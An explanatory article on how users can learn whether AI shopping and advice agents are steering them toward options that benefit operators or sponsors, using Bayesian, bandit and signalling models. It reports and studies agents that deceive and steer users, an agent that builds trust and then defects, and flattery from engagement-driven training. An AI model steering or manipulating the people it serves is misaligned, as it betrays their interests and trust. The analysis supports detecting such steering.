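# How users learn which AI agents to trust when the agents' incentives are hidden

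## What hidden incentives are and what calibrated trust means

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks such as comparing products, sending email or paying for goods. Some companies that supply agents charge the user, some sell advertising, and some take a share of what the user spends. A person who consults several agents therefore deals with several business models, but usually sees only the advice.

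Suppose a user asks three agents which washing machine to buy. A general assistant suggests a mid-priced model from a well-known brand. The shopping agent on a retailer's website suggests the retailer's own-brand machine with a five-year warranty. The adviser in the user's banking app suggests a better machine and a twelve-month loan. The assistant's maker earns money from subscriptions and advertising, the retailer earns its best margin on its own brand, and the bank earns interest on the loan. Any of the three answers could be the best one. But the user can't tell from an answer whether the agent's incentives shaped it, because an honest recommendation of the own-brand machine and a self-serving one can use exactly the same words.

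An agent's *principal* is the person or company whose interests it serves, and one agent can have several. The retailer's agent has at least two, the shopper and the retailer. Their interests mostly coincide, since both want a machine that arrives and works, but they can diverge when the retailer earns a higher margin on one machine than another. A *hidden incentive* is a reward for influencing the user's choice, such as a commission, that nobody tells the user about. *Steering* means moving the user towards an option because it benefits someone other than the user. An incentive doesn't guarantee steering, since the retailer may have built its agent to ignore margins. A user who finds out about a commission still has to work out whether it changed the advice.

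That is harder than it sounds. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences, c the situation, and π the commercial intervention; do(∅) means no intervention. Suppose the retailer's agent would recommend the own-brand machine to 30% of users like this one if margins had no effect, but actually recommends it to 50%, so the influence is 20 percentage points. Three in five of the people who get that recommendation would have got it anyway, so a user can learn very little from one recommendation. The user would need to know the 30% baseline, but normally only the operator can run the system without the intervention. The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone is worse off. Qiu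 and Mei accept that people short of time may benefit from a system that shows them relevant products.

### Competence and loyalty

*Competence* is how often an agent can identify the best option for the user. *Loyalty*, which some papers call honesty, is how far its advice serves the user rather than another principal. Combining the two into one score loses information, as some arithmetic shows, even though a user mostly cares whether the advice was good.

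An agent that can find the best option 95% of the time, but steers the user towards something worse in one purchase out of five, gives the best advice in 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of purchases. Another agent that never steers and finds the best option 76% of the time has the same overall record, but users should treat the two differently. They should rely on the first agent almost completely when nobody is paying to influence the purchase, and very little when somebody is. They should rely on the second agent moderately in both cases. A better model would fix the second agent's errors, but it wouldn't stop the first agent from steering and might make its steering more persuasive.

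Zac and Gal, writing in the online publication ProMarket, describe an experiment with a deliberately disloyal agent. Their 265 participants each had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. One group used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to push more expensive products within the budget. That group spent over a euro more on average, but their purchases had no better user ratings. The assistant didn't need to misstate any facts about the clothes to do this. People who used ordinary ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which had no such instruction, also spent more than people who used normal search, and these assistants favoured established brands. A preference for expensive products can therefore come from whoever is paying for the agent or from the model's own tendencies, and users can't tell which from the amount they spend.

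The same experiment also shows the difference between trust and reliance, which people often confuse. *Trust* is a belief about the agent, and *reliance* is how often or how strongly the user acts on its advice. Participants with an AI assistant reported lower trust than those using ordinary search, but the assistants still raised their spending. Definitions vary a little; *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The difference between trust and reliance matters more than the exact wording. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and argue that trust questionnaires don't measure whether people rely on AI when they should.

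### Measuring calibrated trust

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how often an agent's advice serves the user, task by task. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they mostly infer calibration from reliance. They usually use the judge-advisor framework, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to research on human advice. The participant answers a question, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the adviser's. Weight of advice measures how far they move toward the adviser's answer. Someone who values a used car at $4,000, hears $6,000 and settles on $5,000 has given the advice a weight of one half. Neither measure shows whether the participant was right to follow the advice.

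For that, the researcher needs to know the right answer. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. These have a known weakness. If the user and the agent both pick the same bad machine, the case counts as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses two rates that cover only the cases where user and AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

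- Relative AI reliance = rightly switched ÷ (rightly switched + wrongly kept own answer)
- Relative self-reliance = rightly kept own answer ÷ (rightly kept own answer + wrongly switched)

The invented counts below show how the measures behave when an agent has a hidden incentive. One user makes 100 purchases with a shopping agent, and in 50 of them the agent's operator earns a commission on one of the options. "Right" means the best option for the user.

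| First choice | Advice | Final choice | No commission | Commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | 24 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (rightly switched) | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (wrongly kept) | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (rightly kept) | 1 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (wrongly switched) | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 10 |
| Total | | | 50 | 50 |

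(In the last row of cases the user and the agent chose the same wrong option. Two other combinations are possible and don't occur here.)

Over all 100 purchases, the user chose wrongly in 31 of the 36 cases where the agent's advice was wrong, so over-reliance is 86%. Under-reliance is 6 out of 64, or 9%. Relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 5 out of 25, or 20%. In disagreements, this user switched 80% of the time whether the agent was right or wrong, and so did not distinguish good advice from bad.

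Overall, the agent still seems to help, since the user would have made 59 right choices alone and made 63 with it. The problem shows only when the purchases are split by commission. Where no commission was at stake, the advice raised the number of right choices from 29 to 41. Where there was one, it cut the number from 30 to 22. A user who kept following the agent on purchases without a commission and ignored it on the rest would have made 71 right choices, which is why the definition of calibrated trust includes "task by task". The example also shows why an experiment should report both relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. For this better-calibrated user, the first rises to 84% but the second falls to 53%, so an experiment that reported only relative AI reliance would score the improvement as a decline. However, the user in the example can't see which purchases carry a commission.

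Real participants also struggle to reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved the overall score by two to four percentage points. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, so the results don't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

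These measures are an imperfect fit for hidden incentives. They count mistakes without recording who profits from them. They also need a known right answer, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out may not exist for personal advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed score each interaction separately and provide little evidence on how reliance develops over time, which matters most for learning whom to trust.

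### How an agent comes to serve someone else

The most familiar route is advertising, where a company pays the platform to put its product in front of the user. A clearly labelled ad under an answer doesn't count as a hidden incentive here, because the user can see it and discount it. An ad inside the answer can be hidden. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei had found no documented commercial system that disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content in the generated text. Researchers have already designed such auctions, including ones in which advertisers bid over the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

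With an affiliate commission, the seller pays the agent's operator only when a sale goes through. Even if every seller pays the same percentage, the operator earns more when the user buys a more expensive machine and nothing when the user repairs the old one. If only some sellers pay, the operator also gains when the user chooses one of those sellers.

An operator can also favour its own products, as the bank does with its loan. No outside company pays for this, so there is no sponsor to name on a label. Zac and Gal note that shoppers used to get reviews, endorsements and store rankings from fairly separate sources and could decide how much weight to give each. An assistant inside a store, such as Amazon's Rufus, combines advice with selling.

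The system prompt is the set of instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message, and users normally don't see it. Zac and Gal's experiment shows that an instruction to steer users can be enough to raise spending. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions under which Meta's deployed assistant maps users and their contacts, including people who don't use it. Those instructions concern data, not commissions, but they show how much of an agent's behavior can depend on text users don't see.

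An agent's advice can be biased even when the agent and its operator are both neutral, because the agent gets its facts from tools such as search engines and product feeds. Sellers can pay for placement in those tools or rewrite their product descriptions to suit the agent. Qiu and Mei cite evidence that changes to descriptions alone can shift market share among the products that shopping agents choose. If a paid feed returns only the five machines whose sellers paid to be listed, even a careful comparison of those five will leave out a sixth whose seller didn't pay.

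The last route is training, which needs no seller. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure. If that measure includes how long people stay or how often they return, training favours answers that keep the conversation going. The user with the broken washing machine then gets flattery and follow-up questions where a one-line answer would do. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a list of questions and answers for users, OpenAI denies having this aim: "We don't optimize for time spent." Users can't check that from the chat window.

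Qiu and Mei group commercial influence by source: outside payment to the platform, the platform's preference for its own products, or manipulation by third parties without the platform's cooperation. All three can look the same to the user. The distinction matters mainly for remedies: disclosure suits paid advertising, antitrust enforcement suits self-preference, and manipulation by outsiders is a security problem.

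### Products and their paymasters in late 2026

ChatGPT now has a large advertising business. OpenAI first tested ads in the United States on 9 February, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave an annualized rate of $3 billion, but EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that this followed a Cyber Monday spike and that the rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

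ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. OpenAI chooses the ads partly by relevance and partly by what advertisers bid, labels them, and places them below the answer. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't alter the answers. If so, the ads are an open incentive rather than a hidden one.

Other companies have set different limits on advertising. Qiu and Mei, citing the companies' own documents, report that Microsoft's Copilot also shows ads below the answer and that Google can place them within AI Overviews, its search result summaries, in some markets. Perplexity sells products directly but says advertisers can't pay to appear among related products. Anthropic says its assistant Claude will stay free of ads and advertisers' influence.

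Hidden incentives matter more with personal agents because these agents act as well as advise. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and that OpenAI opened them in December 2026 to subscribers who pay $20 a month. That plan has no ads. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example in which a Dot notices that a television the user has already bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has a fairly clear reason to offer an agent that does this.

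Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026, has a free tier and paid tiers at $20 and $100 a month. Meta says Muse contains no advertising and keeps conversations away from its ad systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, observes that this depends on Meta's policy rather than the system's design, at least until Meta releases a promised version whose workspace the company can't look into. Within six weeks, more than 10 million people had set up Muse. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

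Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. It told investors this on an earnings call, but a person buying a washing machine may not know. Meta also advertises that Muse can "negotiate on their behalf" (launch announcement, quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). If the fee is a percentage of the price, Meta will earn a little less each time Muse negotiates the price down.

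## How much evidence a user needs to tell a loyal agent from a steering one

A user who can't see who pays an agent can still keep score of how its advice turns out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how long the score has to get before it means much. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of loyalty after an outcome = odds before × (chance of that outcome from a loyal agent ÷ chance of it from a steering agent)

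Suppose loyal agents give good advice 90% of the time and steering agents 70%. The user knows both rates, sees only whether each purchase turned out well or badly, and starts from even odds. Each good outcome multiplies the odds of loyalty by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Each bad one multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, so it takes more than four good outcomes to offset one bad one.

Say the user wants odds of 20 to 1 either way, which is about 95% certainty. Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A good outcome adds 0.2513, a bad one subtracts 1.0986, and the target is ln 20 = 2.9957.

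| | If the agent is loyal | If the agent steers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change per outcome | 0.9 × 0.2513 − 0.1 × 1.0986 = +0.1163 | 0.7 × 0.2513 − 0.3 × 1.0986 = −0.1537 |
| Outcomes needed for 20 to 1 | 2.9957 ÷ 0.1163 = about 26 | 2.9957 ÷ 0.1537 = about 20 |

(The true averages are slightly higher, because the last outcome usually carries the odds past the target.)

Luck matters a lot with so few outcomes. If 24 of 26 outcomes are good, the odds that the agent is loyal are 46 to 1, but if only 23 are good, the odds are 12 to 1. Twelve good outcomes in a row are enough for odds of 20 to 1. 28% of loyal agents will start with such a run, but so will 1.4% of steering agents.

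Users often never find out whether a purchase was the best one, so seeing 26 outcomes can take many more than 26 purchases. If they can check one outcome in four, they need about 103 purchases to recognize a loyal agent and 78 to recognize a steering one. Judging five agents one at a time would take 515 purchases if all five are loyal and 390 if all five steer. At one purchase a week, that is between seven and a half and ten years, and by then the companies will have replaced all five. Pooling outcomes across users, as ratings do, would be much faster.

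The evidence needed also depends heavily on the gap between how often loyal and steering agents give good advice. If steering agents give good advice 85% of the time instead of 70%, a user needs about 275 checked outcomes to conclude that a loyal agent isn't steering, so an operator that steers only a little is much harder to catch.

### Which way the errors point

Users can't tell some steering agents from loyal ones by counting how often their advice is best. In the earlier example, one agent steered in a fifth of purchases and the other was only less competent, but both gave the best advice 76% of the time. Each outcome is therefore equally likely from either agent, so counting more of them doesn't change the odds that the agent is steering. The two agents differ in where their errors occur.

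Suppose one of five brands is best for the user and the other four are wrong. The weak but loyal agent spreads its errors evenly, so each wrong brand gets a quarter of them. The steering agent's errors fall on its sponsor's brand 90% of the time. If the user knows which brand is the sponsor's, an error on that brand favours steering by 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6 to 1. Three such errors favour it by 3.6³, or about 47 to 1.

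If the user doesn't know the sponsor, three errors on one brand are weaker evidence, because the errors could have repeated on any of the four brands. A loyal agent makes all three errors on the same brand with probability 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625. For a steering agent, the probability is about 0.9³ = 0.729, since the other brands add a negligible amount. The pattern is therefore about 12 times as likely from a steering agent as from a loyal one. Knowing the sponsor makes the same three errors four times as strong as evidence, even if disclosure does nothing else for the user.

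An agent that errs 24% of the time makes three errors in about 13 purchases, so within a few months a user can tell whether it is loyal or steering by looking at which brands the errors favour. The number of errors alone would never show this. Errors can also be evidence of loyalty if the user knows the sponsor, because a loyal agent is 7.5 times as likely as a steering one to make an error that favours some other brand.

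The weak point in this estimate is its assumption that a loyal agent's errors are spread evenly across brands. Zac and Gal found that ordinary assistants favoured established brands without being told to. If 60% of a loyal agent's errors favoured one famous brand that was also the known sponsor, compared with 90% of a steering agent's, three such errors would favour steering by only (0.9 ÷ 0.6)³, or 3.4 to 1. The best comparison is with another agent that has the same habits but is paid by someone else, if the user can find one.

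### Why real purchases teach less

The calculations so far assume that users keep seeing outcomes whatever they believe about the agent. But users mostly see how advice turned out when they follow it, so someone who drops an agent stops learning about it. Users who drop an agent at the first bad outcome within five purchases will drop 83% of steering agents but also 41% of loyal ones, and they won't find out that those agents were loyal.

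Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it occurs even if people only cut back on an option they dislike, without dropping it. In his example, a learner starts with two tries of an option whose true average value is zero, with a standard deviation of one. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The mean of learners' final averages is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten more tries largely offset a lucky start, while one more try does little to offset an unlucky one. Learners who use Bayes' rule correctly are right on average, but Denrell proves that, with normally distributed values, most of them end up too pessimistic. Feedback on the options people turn down should help, and *Why So Cynical?*, an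 experiment on trust between strangers, found that participants who got such feedback were less cynical.

The hot stove effect does at least spare users from steering agents, since people keep using an agent they overrate and so get the evidence that corrects them. That protection fails when the evidence never comes. Economists distinguish experience goods, which reveal their quality in use, from *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term, and repairs are the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, separate three ways to cheat the buyer of a credence good:

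- undertreatment, where the seller provides too little to solve the problem
- overtreatment, where the seller provides more than the buyer needs
- overcharging, where the seller bills for something more expensive than was provided

Undertreatment tends to show because the car still doesn't start, but a driver whose mechanic overtreats, replacing the whole engine when an adjustment would have done, has a working car and sees nothing wrong. A customer is equally likely to be satisfied whether the mechanic is honest or overtreats, so by Bayes' rule even a thousand satisfied purchases don't change the odds that the mechanic is honest. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. A patient who accepted the treatment would have had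 healthy teeth afterwards and no reason to complain.

Users can't fully judge much of what agents recommend, even after buying it. A shopper who replaces a broken washing machine can tell whether the new one washes, but not whether a cheaper machine would have lasted as long or whether a five-year warranty was worth buying.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, buyers can make up for the missing evidence by looking at the seller's margins. If a mechanic makes the same profit on a large repair as on a small one, he has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Competition pushes sellers towards equal margins when buyers can verify which repair they got, and are otherwise similar and committed to the mechanic who made the diagnosis. But a hidden commission is a margin the buyer can't see, so users of AI agents may not be able to judge by margins either.

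Even a buyer who can work out the margins may not think to do so. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets in which four expert agents sold treatments to four consumer agents over 16 rounds, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The consumer agents learned to buy when prices were low, but they didn't work out what the margins implied about the experts' motives. The experts kept trying to cheat unless the researchers gave them an explicit concern for others. In some markets, consumers could recognise an expert that had served them before, but this had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty. The study tested one model in a stylised market, but its results are evidence against the idea that users can simply rely on another AI to keep track of which agents are honest.

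Seeing the incentive directly worked better. In the experiments with human buyers in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human experts could delegate to an AI and choose its objective. When buyers could see that objective, experts whose AI had a stated concern for others won customers from self-interested experts. The efficiency gains disappeared when the objective was hidden. Each market lasted only one round, so buyers had no track record to consult.

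Steering is harder to detect when an agent does it only on rare, large purchases. Suppose an agent gives loyal advice on 19 purchases out of 20 and steers on the twentieth, the expensive one, where its rate of good advice falls from 90% to 70%. Its overall rate is 89%. A user who keeps one score for all purchases would need about 5,700 checked outcomes to conclude that a loyal agent isn't steering in this way. A user who scores large purchases separately would need 26 of them, or roughly 515 purchases in all, which is still far too many for a household that buys a washing machine every ten years. Meanwhile, good advice on small purchases leads the user to trust the agent, though it isn't evidence of how the agent handles large ones.

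### When the agent changes

A track record also goes out of date. An operator can change an agent's instructions or its commercial deals overnight, and Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse would be one such change. Suppose a user has seen 36 good outcomes and 4 bad ones, which makes the odds 105 to 1 that the agent is loyal, and then an update makes the agent steer. If the user keeps adding new outcomes to the old score, it takes about 30 more on average to return to even odds, and about 50 to reach 20 to 1 that the agent is steering.

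A more careful user might assume that each update has a 1 in 20 chance of turning a loyal agent into a steering one. When the update arrives, the odds that the agent is loyal drop from 105:1 to about 16:1 before any new evidence comes in. If the agent now steers, the user returns to even odds after about 18 outcomes instead of 30. But if the update changed nothing, the user needs about 16 more outcomes to rebuild the old odds.

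Learning theory describes the same trade-off with a *learning rate*, the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome by which a learner moves. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, give the best rate for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as how many dollars the user overpaid:

learning rate = (w + v) ÷ (w + v + s)

Here w is the learner's current uncertainty, v is how much the true value tends to change between outcomes, and s is the random noise in each outcome. All three are variances. If the true value never changes (v = 0), a learner with w = 1 and s = 8 should move its estimate 11% of the way towards a new outcome. If v rises to 3, it should move 33% of the way. If v stays at 0 and the noise doubles to s = 16, it should move only 6% of the way.

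Change and noise are hard to tell apart because both produce surprising outcomes. Piray and Daw point out that consecutive outcomes resemble each other after a real change, whereas noise scatters them. Three bad purchases in a row just after an update should therefore worry a user more than three spread over a year. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025), however, the 70 participants learned faster when the world was changeable but didn't reliably slow down when it was noisy, apparently because they mistook noise for change. By contrast, a foraging experiment, *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, found lower learning rates in the changeable condition.

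### Trying agents or sticking with one

A user can choose sensibly between two agents without being 95% certain about either. This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, plays one at a time, and learns only about the machine played. Playing the machine that has paid best so far earns more now, but trying another may reveal a better one.

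Suppose a user's regular agent gives good advice 81% of the time. A new agent is equally likely to be loyal, giving good advice 90% of the time, or steering, giving it 70% of the time, so its expected rate is 80%. Trying it once therefore lowers the chance of good advice on that purchase by one percentage point. If the advice turns out to be good, which has an 80% chance, the new agent's expected rate rises to 81.25% and the user should stay with it. If the advice is bad, the user should go back to the regular agent. On average, the trial adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 points to every later purchase, which outweighs the initial loss if the user has more than five purchases left after the trial. Fewer are needed if the user keeps learning after the first trial. Someone taking out a single mortgage has no later purchases to benefit from, so they should use the regular agent.

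Users can do better by asking which agent to trust for each kind of purchase, a problem researchers call a *contextual* bandit. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) measures miscalibrated trust as the reward a team loses by following the wrong opinions, and uses a bandit algorithm to signal when to follow the AI. On data from three earlier studies, the algorithm's choices earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants' choices. This evidence doesn't show that live users would heed the signal, and the method can't solve the credence problem because it needs to know what each decision earned.

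Sorting decisions by type also requires more evidence, because each type needs its own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person who learns when to rely on an AI from both sides' stated confidence, and who finds out the right answer after every decision. It proves a lower bound on the person's expected total loss, compared with the best possible rule, that grows with √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels the person and the AI use, and T is the number of decisions. Halving the average loss per decision in this bound takes four times as many decisions, and going from two confidence levels on each side to five multiplies the bound by 2.5. The problem gets easier when the AI's confidence aligns with the person's own. Users of shopping agents, who see far less feedback, should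 expect to do worse.

### When checking is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and a user who checks everything might as well not have an agent. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this by defining trust as reduced checking. Developers in the model supply either safe or unsafe AI. The paper is about safety rather than commissions, but its model also applies to commissions if the extra cost of safety represents the income a loyal operator gives up.

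Each user meets one developer for ten rounds. A safe system gives the user 4 points a round and an unsafe one costs 0.8. Each check costs an amount ε. In the main simulations, users who start out checking every round can relax after three good rounds, or give up after three bad ones, and then check only a quarter of the time. The payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
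| --- | --- | --- |
| Always use the AI, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε |
| Check, then trust | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε |
| Check, then distrust | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε |

Users who check lose much less to an unsafe developer because they leave after one round. Whether that justifies the effort of checking depends on how common unsafe developers are. By these payoffs, when ε is 0.1, checking and then trusting is better than never checking once about 7% of developers are unsafe. When ε is 0.5, the threshold is about 52%. When ε is above 0.72, checking and then trusting is never the better choice.

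Safety lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 a round, while the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer therefore earns 3.9 a round, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. But an unsafe developer averages just 0.39 a round from a user who checks. As long as everyone starts out using the AI, safety becomes more profitable when about 11% of users check, so a few vigilant users can protect the rest.

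That also makes the protection fragile. Once developers behave well, users who check are spending effort on protection that everyone else gets without checking. Bashir and colleagues modeled how populations of users and developers change over time as they copy whichever strategies earn more. When checking took little effort, developers became safe and most users settled on checking and then distrusting. At ε = 0.5, the populations cycled: users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users started checking again. At ε = 1, more users first adopted the technology without checking, developers exploited this, and users then abandoned the technology.

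An outcome in which AI is safe and everyone uses it without checking is stable only if the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety. Without a penalty that large, safe and widely used AI depends on some users continuing to check.

In a second set of simulations, users and developers learned by trial and error from their own results instead of copying others. Safe development then persisted at higher checking costs, because occasional experimenting kept some users checking. With more experimenting, 56% of developers were still safe at ε = 2. Faster learning reduced safety because users stopped checking sooner. A user who learns quickly is more likely to notice that an agent has changed, but may also decide too soon that checking is a waste of time.

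The model leaves out much of what makes hidden incentives hard to detect. Its checks show with certainty whether the developer behaved well, whereas a single purchase in the opening example shifts the odds by a factor of 1.29 or 3. If a reliable check requires observing 20 or more outcomes, ε is large, and the model's results then suggest that users will either use the agent without checking or abandon it. The model also assumes that all users face the same costs and risks, and its simulations aren't fitted to data on real users.

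Its developers also never change their behavior. An earlier paper, *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), includes a player that cooperates until its partner trusts it and then defects for good. If the game lasts ten rounds, the player needs three to earn trust, and its partner has a one-in-four chance of checking in each later round, the player exploits its partner in about three and a half of the remaining seven rounds on average.

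## Signalling models of one adviser with a hidden interest

Assuming that a steering agent gives good advice 70% of the time simplifies the arithmetic, but a real operator can choose when to steer and will probably take the user's suspicions into account. Economists study this kind of problem as a *signalling game*, in which one party knows something and sends a message, and the other decides how to respond. They look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own.

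A message is easiest to believe when sending it is harder for a dishonest sender than for an honest one. Economists call this *costly signalling*, and the classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't see how able a worker is, but able workers find it easier to get a degree. If the extra pay for graduates makes a degree worthwhile only for able workers, a degree proves ability even if the graduate learned nothing useful.

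An operator could do something similar with a guarantee. Suppose it earns $10 on each purchase and promises to pay the user $50 whenever its advice turns out to be bad. If loyal agents give bad advice 10% of the time, the guarantee costs a loyal operator $5 a purchase on average. If steering agents give bad advice 30% of the time, it costs a steering operator $15, which is more than the purchase earns. Only loyal operators would offer the guarantee, so users could trust any agent that came with one. The same holds for any payout between about $33 and $100.

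Hidden commissions narrow that range. If a steering operator also collects an average of $8 a purchase from sellers, the payout has to exceed $60 to deter it. If it collects $20, any payout large enough to deter it would wipe out the loyal operator's earnings. The guarantee works only if users notice bad advice, and someone who buys an unnecessary warranty may never realise the advice was bad.

### What cheap talk can convey

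*Cheap talk* is advice that the user can't verify at the time and that doesn't directly affect the adviser's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser can still convey information through cheap talk, but only roughly. In equilibrium, the adviser divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in.

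Suppose the best amount for a user to spend on a washing machine is equally likely to be anything from $500 to $2,000. The agent knows the right figure and the user doesn't. Because of a commission, the agent would like the user to spend $75 more than that, which is 1/20 of the range, and the user knows about this bias. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between what the user spends and what that party prefers.

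Exact advice can't stay credible here. If the user believed the agent's figures, the agent would add $75 to them. The user would learn to subtract $75, the agent would start adding $150, and so on. Vague advice can stay credible because it rules out small exaggerations. An agent that can say only "basic", "mid-range" or "premium" has to move up a whole category to exaggerate, and that may push the user's spending higher than even the agent wants.

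The cut-offs between categories follow from this. On a scale from 0 to 1, call the cut-offs a₁, a₂ and so on, and the bias b. The user responds to each message by choosing the middle of its interval. When the truth is exactly at a cut-off, the agent must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so its preferred point, aᵢ + b, has to be halfway between the two choices they lead to. That gives:

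aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one before, or 1/5 longer when b is 1/20. Three intervals have lengths x, x + 1/5 and x + 2/5. These add up to 1 when x is 2/15, so the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth interval won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 6/5.

| Message | Best amount to spend | User spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $500 to $700 | $600 |
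| Mid-range | $700 to $1,200 | $950 |
| Premium | $1,200 to $2,000 | $1,600 |

For example, when the best amount is $700, the agent wants the user to spend $775, which is halfway between $600 and $950. The advice is least precise for expensive machines because the agent wants to exaggerate the amount.

With the biased agent, the user's mean squared error is 0.0159 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.0833 without advice and zero with a loyal agent. The typical (root-mean-square) error is $189 with the biased agent and $433 without advice. The user spends the right amount on average, so isn't fooled, but loses about a fifth of the value of loyal advice. The agent is also worse off than if it could commit to telling the truth.

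The user would do even better by letting the agent choose the machine. The agent would overspend by $75 every time, which is a smaller error than $189. In this example, handing over the decision is better for the user than asking for advice as long as the bias is below $433. This supports letting agents buy things as well as recommend them, but only if the user knows the bias is small.

As the bias grows, the advice gets vaguer. A bias of $187.50 leaves only two messages, with a cut-off at $875. At $375 the only equilibrium is *babbling*, where the messages are unrelated to the truth and the user ignores them. Babbling can be an equilibrium in cheap talk however small the bias, because an agent that nobody listens to has no reason to say anything informative.

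Lying can have consequences for an agent, since a false statement may break the law or the developer's rules. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies cases between cheap talk and models in which advisers can withhold facts but can't lie about them. According to the summary in *Good Lies* (2019), a study of misreporting by advisers, when lying has consequences for the adviser, the advice reveals more at the lower end, but advisers with different information still send the same messages at the top.

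### When the user doesn't know the bias

The washing machine example assumes that the user knows about the $75. *Good Lies* also describes a model by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which investors don't know whether a financial analyst is biased towards optimism. The analyst can then truthfully reveal only bad news. For a user who suspects a hidden commission, "don't buy this" should be more convincing than "buy this".

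Repeated dealings give the agent a reason to behave well, at least for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. Advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and a disloyal adviser may at some point benefit from using that credibility to mislead.

As an invented example, suppose a trusted agent earns $4 a month from a user and expects to keep that user for two more years, so its reputation is worth $96. If the user is certain to discover any steering, the agent can steer only once before losing that income. Steering would be unprofitable for a $30 commission on a vacuum cleaner but profitable for a $300 commission on a loan.

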